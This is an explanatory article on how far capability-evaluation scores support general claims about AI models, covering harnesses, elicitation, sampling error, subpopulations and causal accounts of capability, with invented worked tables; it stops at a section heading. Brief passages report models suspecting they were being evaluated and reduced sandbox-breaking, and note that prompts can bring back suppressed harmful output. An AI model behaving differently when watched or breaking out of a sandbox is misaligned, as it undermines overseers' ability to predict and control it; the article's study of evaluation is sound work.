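# Generalising from capability evaluations to claims about an AI model

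## What capability evaluations measure and what is claimed from them

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, marks the outputs and reports a score. Many evaluations test large language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions. The tasks range from school arithmetic to finding security flaws in software. Developers test their models before release, and government institutes, academic groups and outside firms also run tests.

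A model's score on 200 arithmetic problems is mainly of interest as evidence about how it would do on problems it hasn't been given, about a broader skill such as mathematical reasoning, or about how well it would work as a homework helper. Each of these conclusions is an inference from the tested cases, and it can be wrong even when the evaluator has run the test correctly.

### From item to score

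An item is one test case, such as a question or a task, with a rule for scoring the answer. For example, an item might ask how many rolls a baker made if she filled 14 bags with 6 rolls each and had 5 rolls left over. The correct answer, 89, scores one point, and any other number scores zero. Many items together form an evaluation suite, which often combines several benchmarks (standard sets of items that evaluators reuse).

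The harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies prompts, tools and memory and limits time or computation. For the baker problem, the harness might add an instruction to show the working, offer a calculator, or cut the answer off after fifty words. Any of these could turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. Published scores are therefore hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions of it, different tools or different settings. The company whose servers run the model can also matter. According to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), two providers may serve the same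 underlying model with materially different capabilities.

Evaluators also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. They reword the prompt, allow more computation for reasoning, or fix a format that the model keeps misreading. With too little elicitation, the score understates what the model can do. But if evaluators tune the prompt on the same items used for the final score, it may work well only on those items. The guide therefore recommends separate sets, with a rule of thumb of 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the reported result.

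Scores also depend on chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model may solve the baker problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and some variation remains even at the setting that should remove it. Evaluators therefore run each item several times and must choose how to combine the runs. Suppose a suite has 200 word problems and the model attempts each one five times. It solves 150 of them every time, 30 of them three times out of five, and 20 of them never. The average over all 1,000 runs is 84%. The score is 90% if one success in five is enough to count a problem as solved, and 75% if all five runs must succeed.

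All three figures come from the same outputs, but they measure different things. The 90% is useful to someone who can check the answers and keep a good one, while the 75% is closer to what matters where nobody checks. The average is the usual choice. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about capability, never a direct measurement of it, and that a plain average assumes every item is equally informative. Whether the baker problem deserves the same weight as a harder one depends on what a capability is, which is disputed.

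### Five claims that might rest on the score

With 84% in hand, an evaluator could assert any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model solved the baker problem in this run.
2. The model usually solves the baker problem.
3. The model solves arithmetic word problems of this kind.
4. The model has a general capability for mathematical reasoning.
5. The model will succeed as a homework helper for ten-year-olds.

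The record of the run is almost enough to establish the claim about this run. Some doubt remains because a model with internet access might have looked up the answer, which the international guide lists among the ways a model can score highly without solving the task. Philosophers call a claim about one particular run or event a token-level claim, and a claim about a kind of model, task or event a type-level claim.

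A claim that a model "usually" solves a problem covers runs that nobody has made. Five correct answers out of five are weaker evidence for it than they may seem, because a model that fails the baker problem one time in five would still get five straight successes about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The claim is also specific to the harness used in the test, since a model that usually reaches 89 with a calculator may not do so without one.

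The claim that the model solves problems of this kind covers more than the 200 in the suite, so whoever makes it has to say which problems it covers. The target population is the set of cases that the person making a general claim intends it to cover. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises a statistical study of February 2026. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider universe of similar questions.

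A claim about the 200 problems in the invented suite needs a different margin of error from a claim about the wider population. At 95% confidence, the margin on the 84% result is a little over one percentage point either way for those 200 problems, because chance enters only through variation between runs. For the wider population it is a little over four points, because the selection of problems also involved chance. The wider margin still assumes that the 200 problems resemble a random sample from the target population, but benchmark builders seldom sample that way. The textbook chapter *Validity* criticises their tendency to use convenient samples of existing data instead.

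Mathematical reasoning is a different kind of target from performance on word problems, so adding more word problems to a test does not make it a test of mathematical reasoning. *Validity* argues that larger pools of items and tighter intervals improve the estimate of performance on items of the same kind, but do not connect that performance with a hidden general property. The chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with perfectly stable scores whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The best-scoring models are the ones whose training data included the site, and memory of particular solutions produced the ranking.

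*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on Melanie Mitchell's keynote lecture at a large machine-learning conference in 2025, retells the classic case of Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out correct answers to sums with his hoof. An official German study of 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading expressions. Under the conditions of the shows, his record would have supported the claim that he usually got a particular sum right, and a similar claim about other sums, but it gave no support to the claim that he could calculate.

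Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. They imagine a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It is reasonable to guess that the system could also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further beyond the test results, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad scores are poor evidence of these. They add that a test too narrow to support the broad claim can still be good evidence for a modest one.

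The homework claim depends on how children use the model. They leave out half the question, misspell "rolls", or ask for a hint instead of the answer. A correct answer is also not enough, since a model can reach 89 and explain it so badly that the child learns nothing. The claim about a use is therefore usually the hardest of the five to support, but it doesn't have to rest on the claim about general capability. Salaudeen and colleagues allow for a claim that rests directly on a measurement. If a publisher wanted a model only to check the answer key of a workbook full of baker problems, the 84% would be decent evidence about that job, regardless of how well the model reasons mathematically in general. It would probably also be a reason to keep a human checker.

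Test conditions can also differ from use when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's news report *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers two models from the AI company Anthropic. The company acknowledges that both said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

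Claims of very different strength appear side by side. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the same two models, reports improvements in the general capabilities of "coding, reasoning, and vision". The next sentence lists individual feats, including formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Help Net Security gives a third type of result, a suite score showing that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published security flaws. This score is direct evidence about known flaws, but undiscovered flaws are a different target population and may be harder to find.

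### Dividing a suite into subpopulations

A subpopulation is a set of cases that share conditions which may affect success. The cases can be items, settings or people. A suite has no single correct division into subpopulations. An evaluator could group the 200 word problems by topic (money, distances, ages), by length, by wording, or by language if the suite has translations. The evaluator could also group them by whether the harness offered a calculator, or by whether a teacher or a ten-year-old wrote the prompt. These groups overlap, so the baker problem is short, about food, in English and, in some runs, without a calculator.

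Jo and Wilson have a formula that shows why such conditions need separate attention. They write the score on an item as a sum:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The observed score on item *i* is the sum of the model's underlying score on that item (θᵢ), three systematic shifts, and random error (εᵢ). The shift s(xᵢ) comes from the way the item is phrased, r(h) from settings such as the degree of randomness, and g(c) from the surrounding context, such as standing instructions to the model. Random error averages out over many runs, but the shifts remain if the evaluator uses the same phrasing, settings and context each time. Most benchmarks use only one phrasing per question.

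A single average can hide a lot of this. Suppose 160 of the 200 invented problems are short and 40 are long, with details that are irrelevant to the solution. The model succeeds in 95% of its runs on the short ones and 40% of its runs on the long ones, so the average is still 84%. If half of real homework problems are long, the same success rates would give an average of 67.5% on homework, only because the mix of problems is different.

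Real suites show similar differences. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that chemistry was particularly difficult for them compared with physics and biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were a weak guide to which questions were difficult for the models, so divisions that seem natural to people may not match differences in a model's performance.

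Two groups of items can also have the same average score but vary in different ways. In another benchmark, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the arguments, the models were more likely to get a different result on a second attempt at the same question. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, so there may be a recognisable group of these problems that someone deciding what to rely on could avoid.

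### Decisions that rest on the general claims

General claims about a model matter because people act on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the tests made before release, treats the model as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities in chemistry and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two slightly earlier models defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. No suite includes an item in which the model replaces such an expert, so Anthropic has to infer the classification from many narrower results. The classification goes together with a choice of safeguards for the released model. When Anthropic again placed a model below CB-2 in November 2026, the blogger Zvi,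 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

The NIST study found that pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions of a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer choosing between two models who mistakes the first result for the second could pay more for an advantage that the evidence does not establish. The stakes are higher in regulation. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier duties for the developer. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST write that claims about a capability such as mathematical reasoning often fail to match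 what the benchmark measured, which may be only accuracy at answering maths problems.

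## A capability as a causal capacity

Whether a benchmark measures a capability depends on what a capability is. On the simplest definition, it is a pattern in the results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which uses test failures to decide what training data a model needs, defines a capability as consistent performance across items with similar conditions. A single failed item is only "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer.

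A pattern of behaviour can have more than one cause, and the cause affects whether the pattern continues. Clever Hans answered very consistently until he could no longer see the questioner's face. Three accounts of capabilities consider what causes the pattern, but they differ on how to treat a model that has a skill and gets a low score because of the prompt's format.

Take the invented model that averaged 84% on 200 arithmetic word problems, and suppose the problems reached it as plain text with room for working. A school then puts the same problems into an electronic form. The form shows one solved example with the answer 24, and it accepts a single number and no working. The model's average falls to 30%. In some of the failed runs it copied the 24, and in others it did the sum and got it wrong. (All scores for this model, here and below, are invented.)

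### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt a long-standing philosophical analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. An evaluator fixes some queries and a rule for success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is an output equal to their sum. The model can do the task if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. Background conditions are everything outside the model's trained parameters and architecture, such as the prompt and the method for picking the next word, so most of them belong to the harness.

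"Trying" in this sense doesn't require intentions. Harding and Sharadin test for it by changing the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the output, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave the output unchanged. If the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the first number were 24, so it doesn't count as an attempt at addition. An output that passes both checks but is wrong counts as a failed attempt.

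The clause about trying is meant to exclude coincidences. BERT, an older language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Without the clause, BERT would have counted as having the capability because of its high scores on the original tests.

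"Reliably" has no fixed threshold. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold depend on the capability, because even one situation in which a model produces hate speech, for example, may be a concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how training changes a model's reasoning, counts a model as reliably solving a task if its probability of success, within a given limit on computation, is at least a threshold δ. If we treat the invented model's success rates over five runs as its true probabilities of success, it reliably solves 180 of the 200 problems when δ is 0.5 but only 150 when δ is 0.8, because it solved 30 of them in only three of the five runs.

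Under the conditional analysis, the model in the school's form example can solve the problems, provided that its record on plain text counts as reliable. The evaluator discards the runs in which the model copied the 24, because those outputs would not change with the numbers in the problem. The remaining failures are real attempts, but they don't rule out the capability, because the definition requires only one suitable set of conditions and plain text is one.

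This is a lenient standard, and the general ability may not matter to a school that can't change its form. Harding and Sharadin also allow for a narrower, deployment-specific ability. To assess it, the evaluator holds fixed whatever the user can't change. In the school's case, the model has the general ability but lacks the one specific to the form. They treat content filters the same way. A model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, even though the model and filter together can't produce any.

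They acknowledge that their test for trying has limits. It can't distinguish between two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the evaluator can't run the half of the test that needs irrelevant changes. If a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, discarding the others leaves little evidence about its reliability.

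### A disposition that varies with the task

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat a capability as a disposition. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, whether or not anything ever does. They write a disposition as

p(v | π, θ)

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, for example giving the right answer to a word problem. π stands for the properties of the situation that affect the behaviour, such as the number of steps in the problem, and θ stands for the properties of the system, which evaluators don't observe directly. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that a system with properties θ will produce behaviour *v* in a situation with properties π. To measure it, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability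 changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several properties vary.

An average over a benchmark is a poor substitute for the curve. Voudouris and colleagues imagine measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

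The account of a capability as a causal capacity rests on three commitments from the philosophical literature on dispositions. First, a disposition needs a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and the situation jointly produce the behaviour. Defining a capability as a pattern in the scores leaves out this causal basis. Second, dispositions come in degrees, so a model can be better or worse at arithmetic, with no sharp line between having the capability and lacking it. Third, it must make sense to compare systems even if nobody has tested them in identical situations.

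Harding and Sharadin include trying in the definition of a capability, whereas Voudouris and colleagues assign most of it to a separate concept, propensity. On their account, a capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives, such as how a user justifies a harmful request. A model could have a strong capability for writing malicious code but a weak propensity to do it.

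Their account gives no simple yes or no for the school's form. The 84% and the 30% are two points on a response surface, and their interpretation depends on why the format matters. If the form makes the problems harder by leaving no room for working, the drop is part of the model's capability profile. If the model mistakes the sample answer for the one it should give, the format looks more like a confound (something that changes the score for reasons unrelated to the capability). Voudouris and colleagues list response format among the confounds in benchmark scores. The invented runs contain both kinds of failure, so a careful evaluator would vary the sample answer and the room for working separately.

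Voudouris and colleagues also want the evaluator to say which system the measurement describes. A glass inside a protective box is still fragile, though the glass and box together may be hard to break. Likewise, the 30% might describe the model under an awkward condition, or it might describe the model and form together, which is a different system with a weaker disposition.

### A contribution that other causes can offset

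The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has a more permissive idea of a causal power. In *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, she describes a capacity, or tendency, as a stable contribution that a cause makes whenever it is present and properly triggered. Her example is a pin that rises towards a magnet. Gravity still makes its usual contribution by pulling the pin down the whole time, but the pin rises because the magnet's pull is stronger.

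She finds the same reasoning in social policy. Well-conducted trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved reading scores there. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores barely improved. The widely accepted explanation is that the small classes did help, but the state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and their quality fell, which cancelled the benefit. Scores might have been even worse if the same teachers and rooms had been used for large classes.

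In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright avoids the word "disposition" because people usually tie a disposition to one kind of result, as they tie fragility to breaking, while a capacity can have very different results in different arrangements. Two electrons repel each other, but with a cylinder, a magnetic field and an insulated chamber in the right places, their repulsion leaves them closer together than they began. She notes that verbs such as "attract" have two senses. In one, a magnet attracts a pin only if the pin moves towards it, and in the other, the magnet attracts the pin as long as it is pulling on it. An arithmetic skill would be a capacity of this kind if it helped a model both to get sums right and, on request, to write convincing wrong options for a multiple-choice test.

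Cartwright doesn't apply this to language models, but it carries over easily. The skill may be raising the model's score on the school's form while the format lowers it. The 30% would then be the net result, and the score would be lower without the skill. But Cartwright also warns that a cause's effect often depends on the whole arrangement. The skill might do nothing in the school's form, and the model might get its 30% from easy problems it would have solved without the skill. In that case, the skill makes no stable contribution across these formats.

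So Harding and Sharadin can credit the model with the general capability from the plain-text results alone, but Cartwright can't yet say whether a capacity is operating in the form. She holds that a cause with a stable tendency acts in the same direction in every background context, where a context is one full setting of the other causes of success. Philosophers call this requirement contextual unanimity. The 30% alone is compatible with the skill helping in the form or being useless there. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know what a similar model without the skill would score.

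### Three comparisons behind causal claims

Saying that something caused a success means that it made a difference compared with some alternative. Cartwright starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two groups differ in only one possible cause of an outcome, and the outcome is more common in one group, that factor must be responsible. For AI models, there are at least three possible comparisons, and each supports a claim about something different.

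Suppose the evaluator has a copy of the model saved before its arithmetic training and gives both versions the problems in both formats.

| Format | Before training | After training | Gain | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 84% | 44 points | 7.9 |
| School's form | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 8.1 |

The training helps in the form too, although the low score hid this. Whether it makes the same contribution in both formats depends on how causes combine. The training adds far fewer percentage points in the form, but it multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by roughly eight in both formats. Physics has rules for combining forces, and these rules justify the claim that gravity is still pulling on the rising pin. There are no comparable rules for combining skills and prompt formats. Voudouris and colleagues say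 that AI research lacks a mature theory even of which features of a task matter.

The gain might also come from the model attempting the problems more often. Suppose the untrained model attempted the plain-text problems in half of its runs, continuing the story about the baker in the others, and got 80% of its attempts right, which gives the 40% in the table. If the trained model attempts every problem and gets 84% right, its score has more than doubled, but its success rate among attempts has risen by only four points. Most of the training's effect was to make the model attempt the task. Harding and Sharadin distinguish two common ways of prompting in the same way. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps to get a model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to write out its steps raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

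The same distinction explains the effects of training a model on human preferences so that it avoids harmful text. The trained model produces hate speech in far fewer situations, but clever prompts or a little further training can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves the underlying ability intact. They also suggest that if a model needs very little training to succeed at a task, this is indirect evidence that it could already do it.

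Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model trained so effectively that no prompt could ever get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem, and mention a repair from the literature on human abilities, which is to require that the model also have a practically available action by which it would do the thing. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

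A very low score before training is open to a similar doubt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes a near-zero success probability to mean that the task is practically impossible for the model in its current state. On the conditional analysis, that conclusion is premature unless someone has checked that the model was attempting the task.

Two models differ in architecture, training data and tuning. If one scores higher on the same items, that is evidence that one or more of these differences helps, but it doesn't show which.

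The conditions an evaluator chooses can also change which model scores higher. Suppose the original model scores 84% on plain text and 30% in the school's form, while a rival scores 80% and 75%. The rival leads by 45 points when both models use the form, but the original leads by four points when each uses the format that suits it best.

Harding and Sharadin think that a fair comparison of capabilities gives each model its own best conditions, because identical conditions may hold one model back more than the other. HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, instead kept its prompts the same across models, on the grounds that prompts are part of what users do. Harding and Sharadin answer that this mixes up what a model can do with what its users can do with it. An evaluator who tailors prompts could find one that gives the answer away. The requirement that the model be trying is meant to rule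 this out, since a model that repeats an answer from its prompt isn't attempting the problem.

They have the better argument if the claim is about the models themselves. But an evaluator who spends a week on prompts for one model and an afternoon on the other has introduced a new difference between them. In practice, "best conditions" also means only the best conditions anyone has found. This matters little to the school, which should buy the rival unless it can change the form.

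Voudouris and colleagues would compare the two models' response curves, or the level of difficulty at which each model's success falls below a chosen threshold. If the curves cross, with one model better on short problems and the other on long ones, no single ranking is right. They criticise item response theory, a popular statistical shortcut from educational testing. In AI, it is usually used to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty from one table of successes and failures. An item counts as difficult simply because many models failed it, and adding stronger models to the table shifts the estimates even though the models already in it haven't changed.

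An uplift test measures how much better people do at a task, often a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer system, when they can use a model. Voudouris and colleagues object that the result depends even more on the people than on the model. Team size affects it, as do the members' motivation, personalities and knowledge of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

A comparison group without the model deals with part of this objection. If the two groups are alike, their members' traits alone can't produce a difference between them, but those traits still affect the size of the difference. A pupil who can already do the baker problem can't improve on it even with a perfect tutor, so a small gain is weak evidence that the model is poor at arithmetic. The test measures the effect of giving these people access to this model.

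Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create malware itself. A model might also be able to create malware when inexperienced programmers can't do so with its help, because they don't know how to ask. Harding and Sharadin leave open when a model's capability implies that its users have it too.

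### When the name of the capability is unclear

People mostly agree on what counts as success in arithmetic, the example so far, but they agree less on what counts as reasoning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a debate about reasoning in which some of the disagreement may be purely verbal. On demanding accounts, a reasoner must take its premises to justify its conclusion, and some accounts also require beliefs. If language models have no beliefs, they can't reason in that sense, however well they score. Other philosophers require only a procedure that works in the same way whatever the subject matter, such as the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The most permissive theories count flexible judgements of similarity by animals without language as reasoning.

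These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model and the same results. People who agree on every causal fact may therefore still disagree about whether a model succeeded because of its capacity for reasoning, which makes that claim hard to assess.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes to define such words through a network of predicted relations. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced this idea in 1955. A researcher first writes down which narrower tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. Freiesleben's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers and judging logical arguments. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and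 be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task and combines the weighted task scores into a score for reasoning. If many models have taken the tests, the researcher can check whether the scores are related as the network predicts. A match supports the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning as the network defines it. If models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, then either the tests are faulty or the network is wrong for language models. The results alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

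Freiesleben prefers this to the causal account of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for fairly narrow behaviours, such as addition, but not a convincing one for reasoning as a whole.

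The proposal makes the word testable, which is clearly better than leaving it undefined. But two researchers with different networks still mean different things by "reasoning", and a network taken from human psychology may not suit models. Freiesleben accepts both objections but defends starting from the human network because readers will understand the word in its human sense anyway.

A more serious difficulty is that the correlations hold across a collection of models, while a capacity belongs to one model. Voudouris and colleagues' complaint about item response theory seems to apply here too, since adding a new family of models to the collection could change the correlations without changing any model already in it. Freiesleben's partial answer is that any causal structures behind the scores should produce systematic correlations, so a good match is at least necessary for the network to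 be right. But a good match isn't sufficient for a causal claim about a particular model.

Voudouris and colleagues have a different reply to people who won't accept talk of capabilities until someone has found the mechanism. They argue that evaluators can measure a capability without knowing what produces it, just as one can measure how a glass responds to force without knowing why the material breaks. Early makers of thermometers made progress despite mistaken theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. Similarly, an evaluator can vary the number of steps in a problem and find where a model starts to fail, without knowing what it computes internally.

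This is a good reply to the demand for a mechanism, but it doesn't define "reasoning". Evaluators still have to choose a behaviour and some properties of the task before they can measure anything. Often the sensible course is to drop the word and claim only that the model usually solves problems of up to, say, six steps.

Even that narrower claim can fall short of describing a capacity in Cartwright's sense. She thinks we ultimately need a theory to establish that a cause makes a stable contribution, because the evidence for one cause's contribution depends on knowing what the other causes contribute and how they combine. The scores measured in the school's form are the same whichever rule of combination is correct, but the claim that training contributes as much in the form as in plain text is roughly true if the right scale is odds and false if it is percentage points.

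## Whether a capacity must help in every context

The choice of scale affects how large a contribution looks, but not its direction. The arithmetic training helps both in plain text and in the school's form, whether we measure the gain in percentage points or odds. Contextual unanimity concerns only direction. On the strict version, a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, so a skill that makes no difference in even one context does not count as a cause of success. The requirement began as a solution to a puzzle about averages, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether it is too strict.

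### An average in the wrong direction

Probabilistic theories of causation start from the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely. Smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it, because smokers are more likely to get it than non-smokers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes a situation in which this comparison gives the wrong answer. Suppose that people in the country smoke far more than people in cities, and that city pollution is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. To put invented numbers on it, let 80% of smokers live in the country and 80% of non-smokers in the city, with these rates of lung cancer:

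| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 4% | 2% |
| City | 16% | 12% |
| Everyone | 6.4% | 10% |

Smoking raises the risk in both places, but smokers as a group get less lung cancer because most of them breathe cleaner air. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses or disappears in its parts, or appears only in the parts. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, but the treated patients do better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates are equal because women, who recover less often in this example, make up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

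Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, observed that all the counterexamples she knew to the idea that causes raise probabilities worked in this way, with the cause correlated with some other factor that had a stronger influence on the effect. Her remedy was to hold the other causes fixed, for example by comparing smokers with non-smokers only among people who are alike in everything else that affects lung cancer. One background context might be country-dwellers with no exposure to asbestos and no inherited susceptibility, and another city-dwellers with both.

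Factors that the cause brings about don't belong in the context. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, then smokers and non-smokers with equal amounts of tar will have the same risk, so holding tar fixed would make smoking look harmless.

Contexts shouldn't be defined by irrelevant factors either. Cartwright's example is a dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men overall. Within most departments the rates were about equal, and the overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants. This counts as a defence against the charge of discrimination, since applying to an oversubscribed department does cause rejection. If the gap had disappeared only when applicants were divided by their skill at roller skating, that would have been no defence. One can nearly always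 find an irrelevant variable that correlates in the right way, so allowing such divisions would defeat almost any true causal claim.

An evaluator who wants to know whether training helped has to divide the test suite according to the other causes of success, so they need to know something about those causes before making the comparison. If they only want to describe the model's results, they can divide the suite in many ways.

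### Four rules and an invented table

Write C for the supposed cause, ¬C for its absence, E for the effect and B for a background context. P(E | C & B) is then the probability of the effect when the cause is present in that context. By Cartwright's rule, C is a cause of E exactly when this inequality holds whichever context B stands for:

P(E | C & B) > P(E | ¬C & B)

In words, the cause raises the probability of the effect in every background context. Brian Skyrms, who noticed the problem of Simpson's paradox at about the same time, proposed a weaker rule:

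P(E | C & B) ≥ P(E | ¬C & B) for every B, with > for at least one B

Here the cause must help in at least one context and do no harm in any. *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1993) compares this to Pareto dominance in economics, where a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

Ellery Eells classified C as a positive cause of E if C raises the probability of E in every context, a negative cause if C lowers it in every context, and neutral if C never changes it. Any other pattern makes C a mixed cause. Eells's classification is relative to a population, so a factor can be a positive cause among city-dwellers and a mixed cause in the country as a whole.

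John Dupré's rule uses an average:

Σ P(E | C & B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | ¬C & B) × P(B)

Each sum runs over all the contexts, and P(B) is the share of the population in context B. The left side minus the right side is the average effect. Dupré thinks of it as the difference the cause would make in a fair sample, one where the other causes are as common as in the population.

All of these rules compare the cause with its absence, but its absence may cover several alternatives. Hitchcock discusses a case in which 20% of patients recover on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose of a drug and 90% on a strong dose. If the patients who don't get the moderate dose are split evenly between the other two groups, 55% of them recover, and the moderate dose seems to prevent recovery. If enough of them get the placebo instead, their recovery rate falls below 40%, and the moderate dose seems to cause recovery.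 For an AI model, it helps to name a single alternative, such as the same model before training.

None of these works deals with AI models. To apply their rules to one, suppose that developers train the arithmetic model from the earlier examples in writing out its working. Suppose also that its success otherwise depends only on whether a problem takes few steps or many and whether the harness cuts the answer off after fifty words. These two conditions make four background contexts. The numbers are invented, and they represent true probabilities, so they contain no sampling error.

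| Context | Problem | Word limit | Success before training | Success after training | Change | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few steps | None | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | Many steps | None | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | Few steps | Fifty words | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | Many steps | Fifty words | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

In context D, the trained model often uses up its fifty words on working before reaching an answer, whereas the untrained model would at least have guessed. In context C, the gain from better working and the loss from unfinished answers cancel out. Holding fixed whether an answer ran past the limit would be a mistake, because training affects that, just as smoking affects the tar in the lungs.

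The average effect is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0 − 0.05 × 0.15 = +0.2325, so overall success rises from 52.75% to 76%. Most people would say the skill helps the model solve arithmetic problems, and Dupré's rule gives the same answer. The skill doesn't meet Cartwright's rule, because it has no effect in C and lowers success in D. It doesn't meet Skyrms's rule because of D. For Eells, the skill is a mixed cause.

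The verdicts change if D never occurs, perhaps because the harness has no word limit for long problems. They also change if D is very common. For example, a tutoring service that works by text message might have shares of 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70.

| Rule | Original shares | Without D | D very common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwright | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Skyrms | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
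| Eells | Mixed cause | Mixed cause | Mixed cause |
| Dupré (average effect) | Cause (+0.2325) | Cause (about +0.25) | Not a cause (−0.075) |

Without D, the skill helps in two contexts and does no harm in the third, which is enough for Skyrms but not for Cartwright. For the text-message service, the average effect is negative, and the training lowers overall success from 38% to 30.5%. Only the frequency of each context has changed, while the model and the training are the same. If D made up two thirds of the cases and A and B the rest, the average effect would be zero, even though the training makes a difference in all three.

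### How the strict rule deals with exceptions

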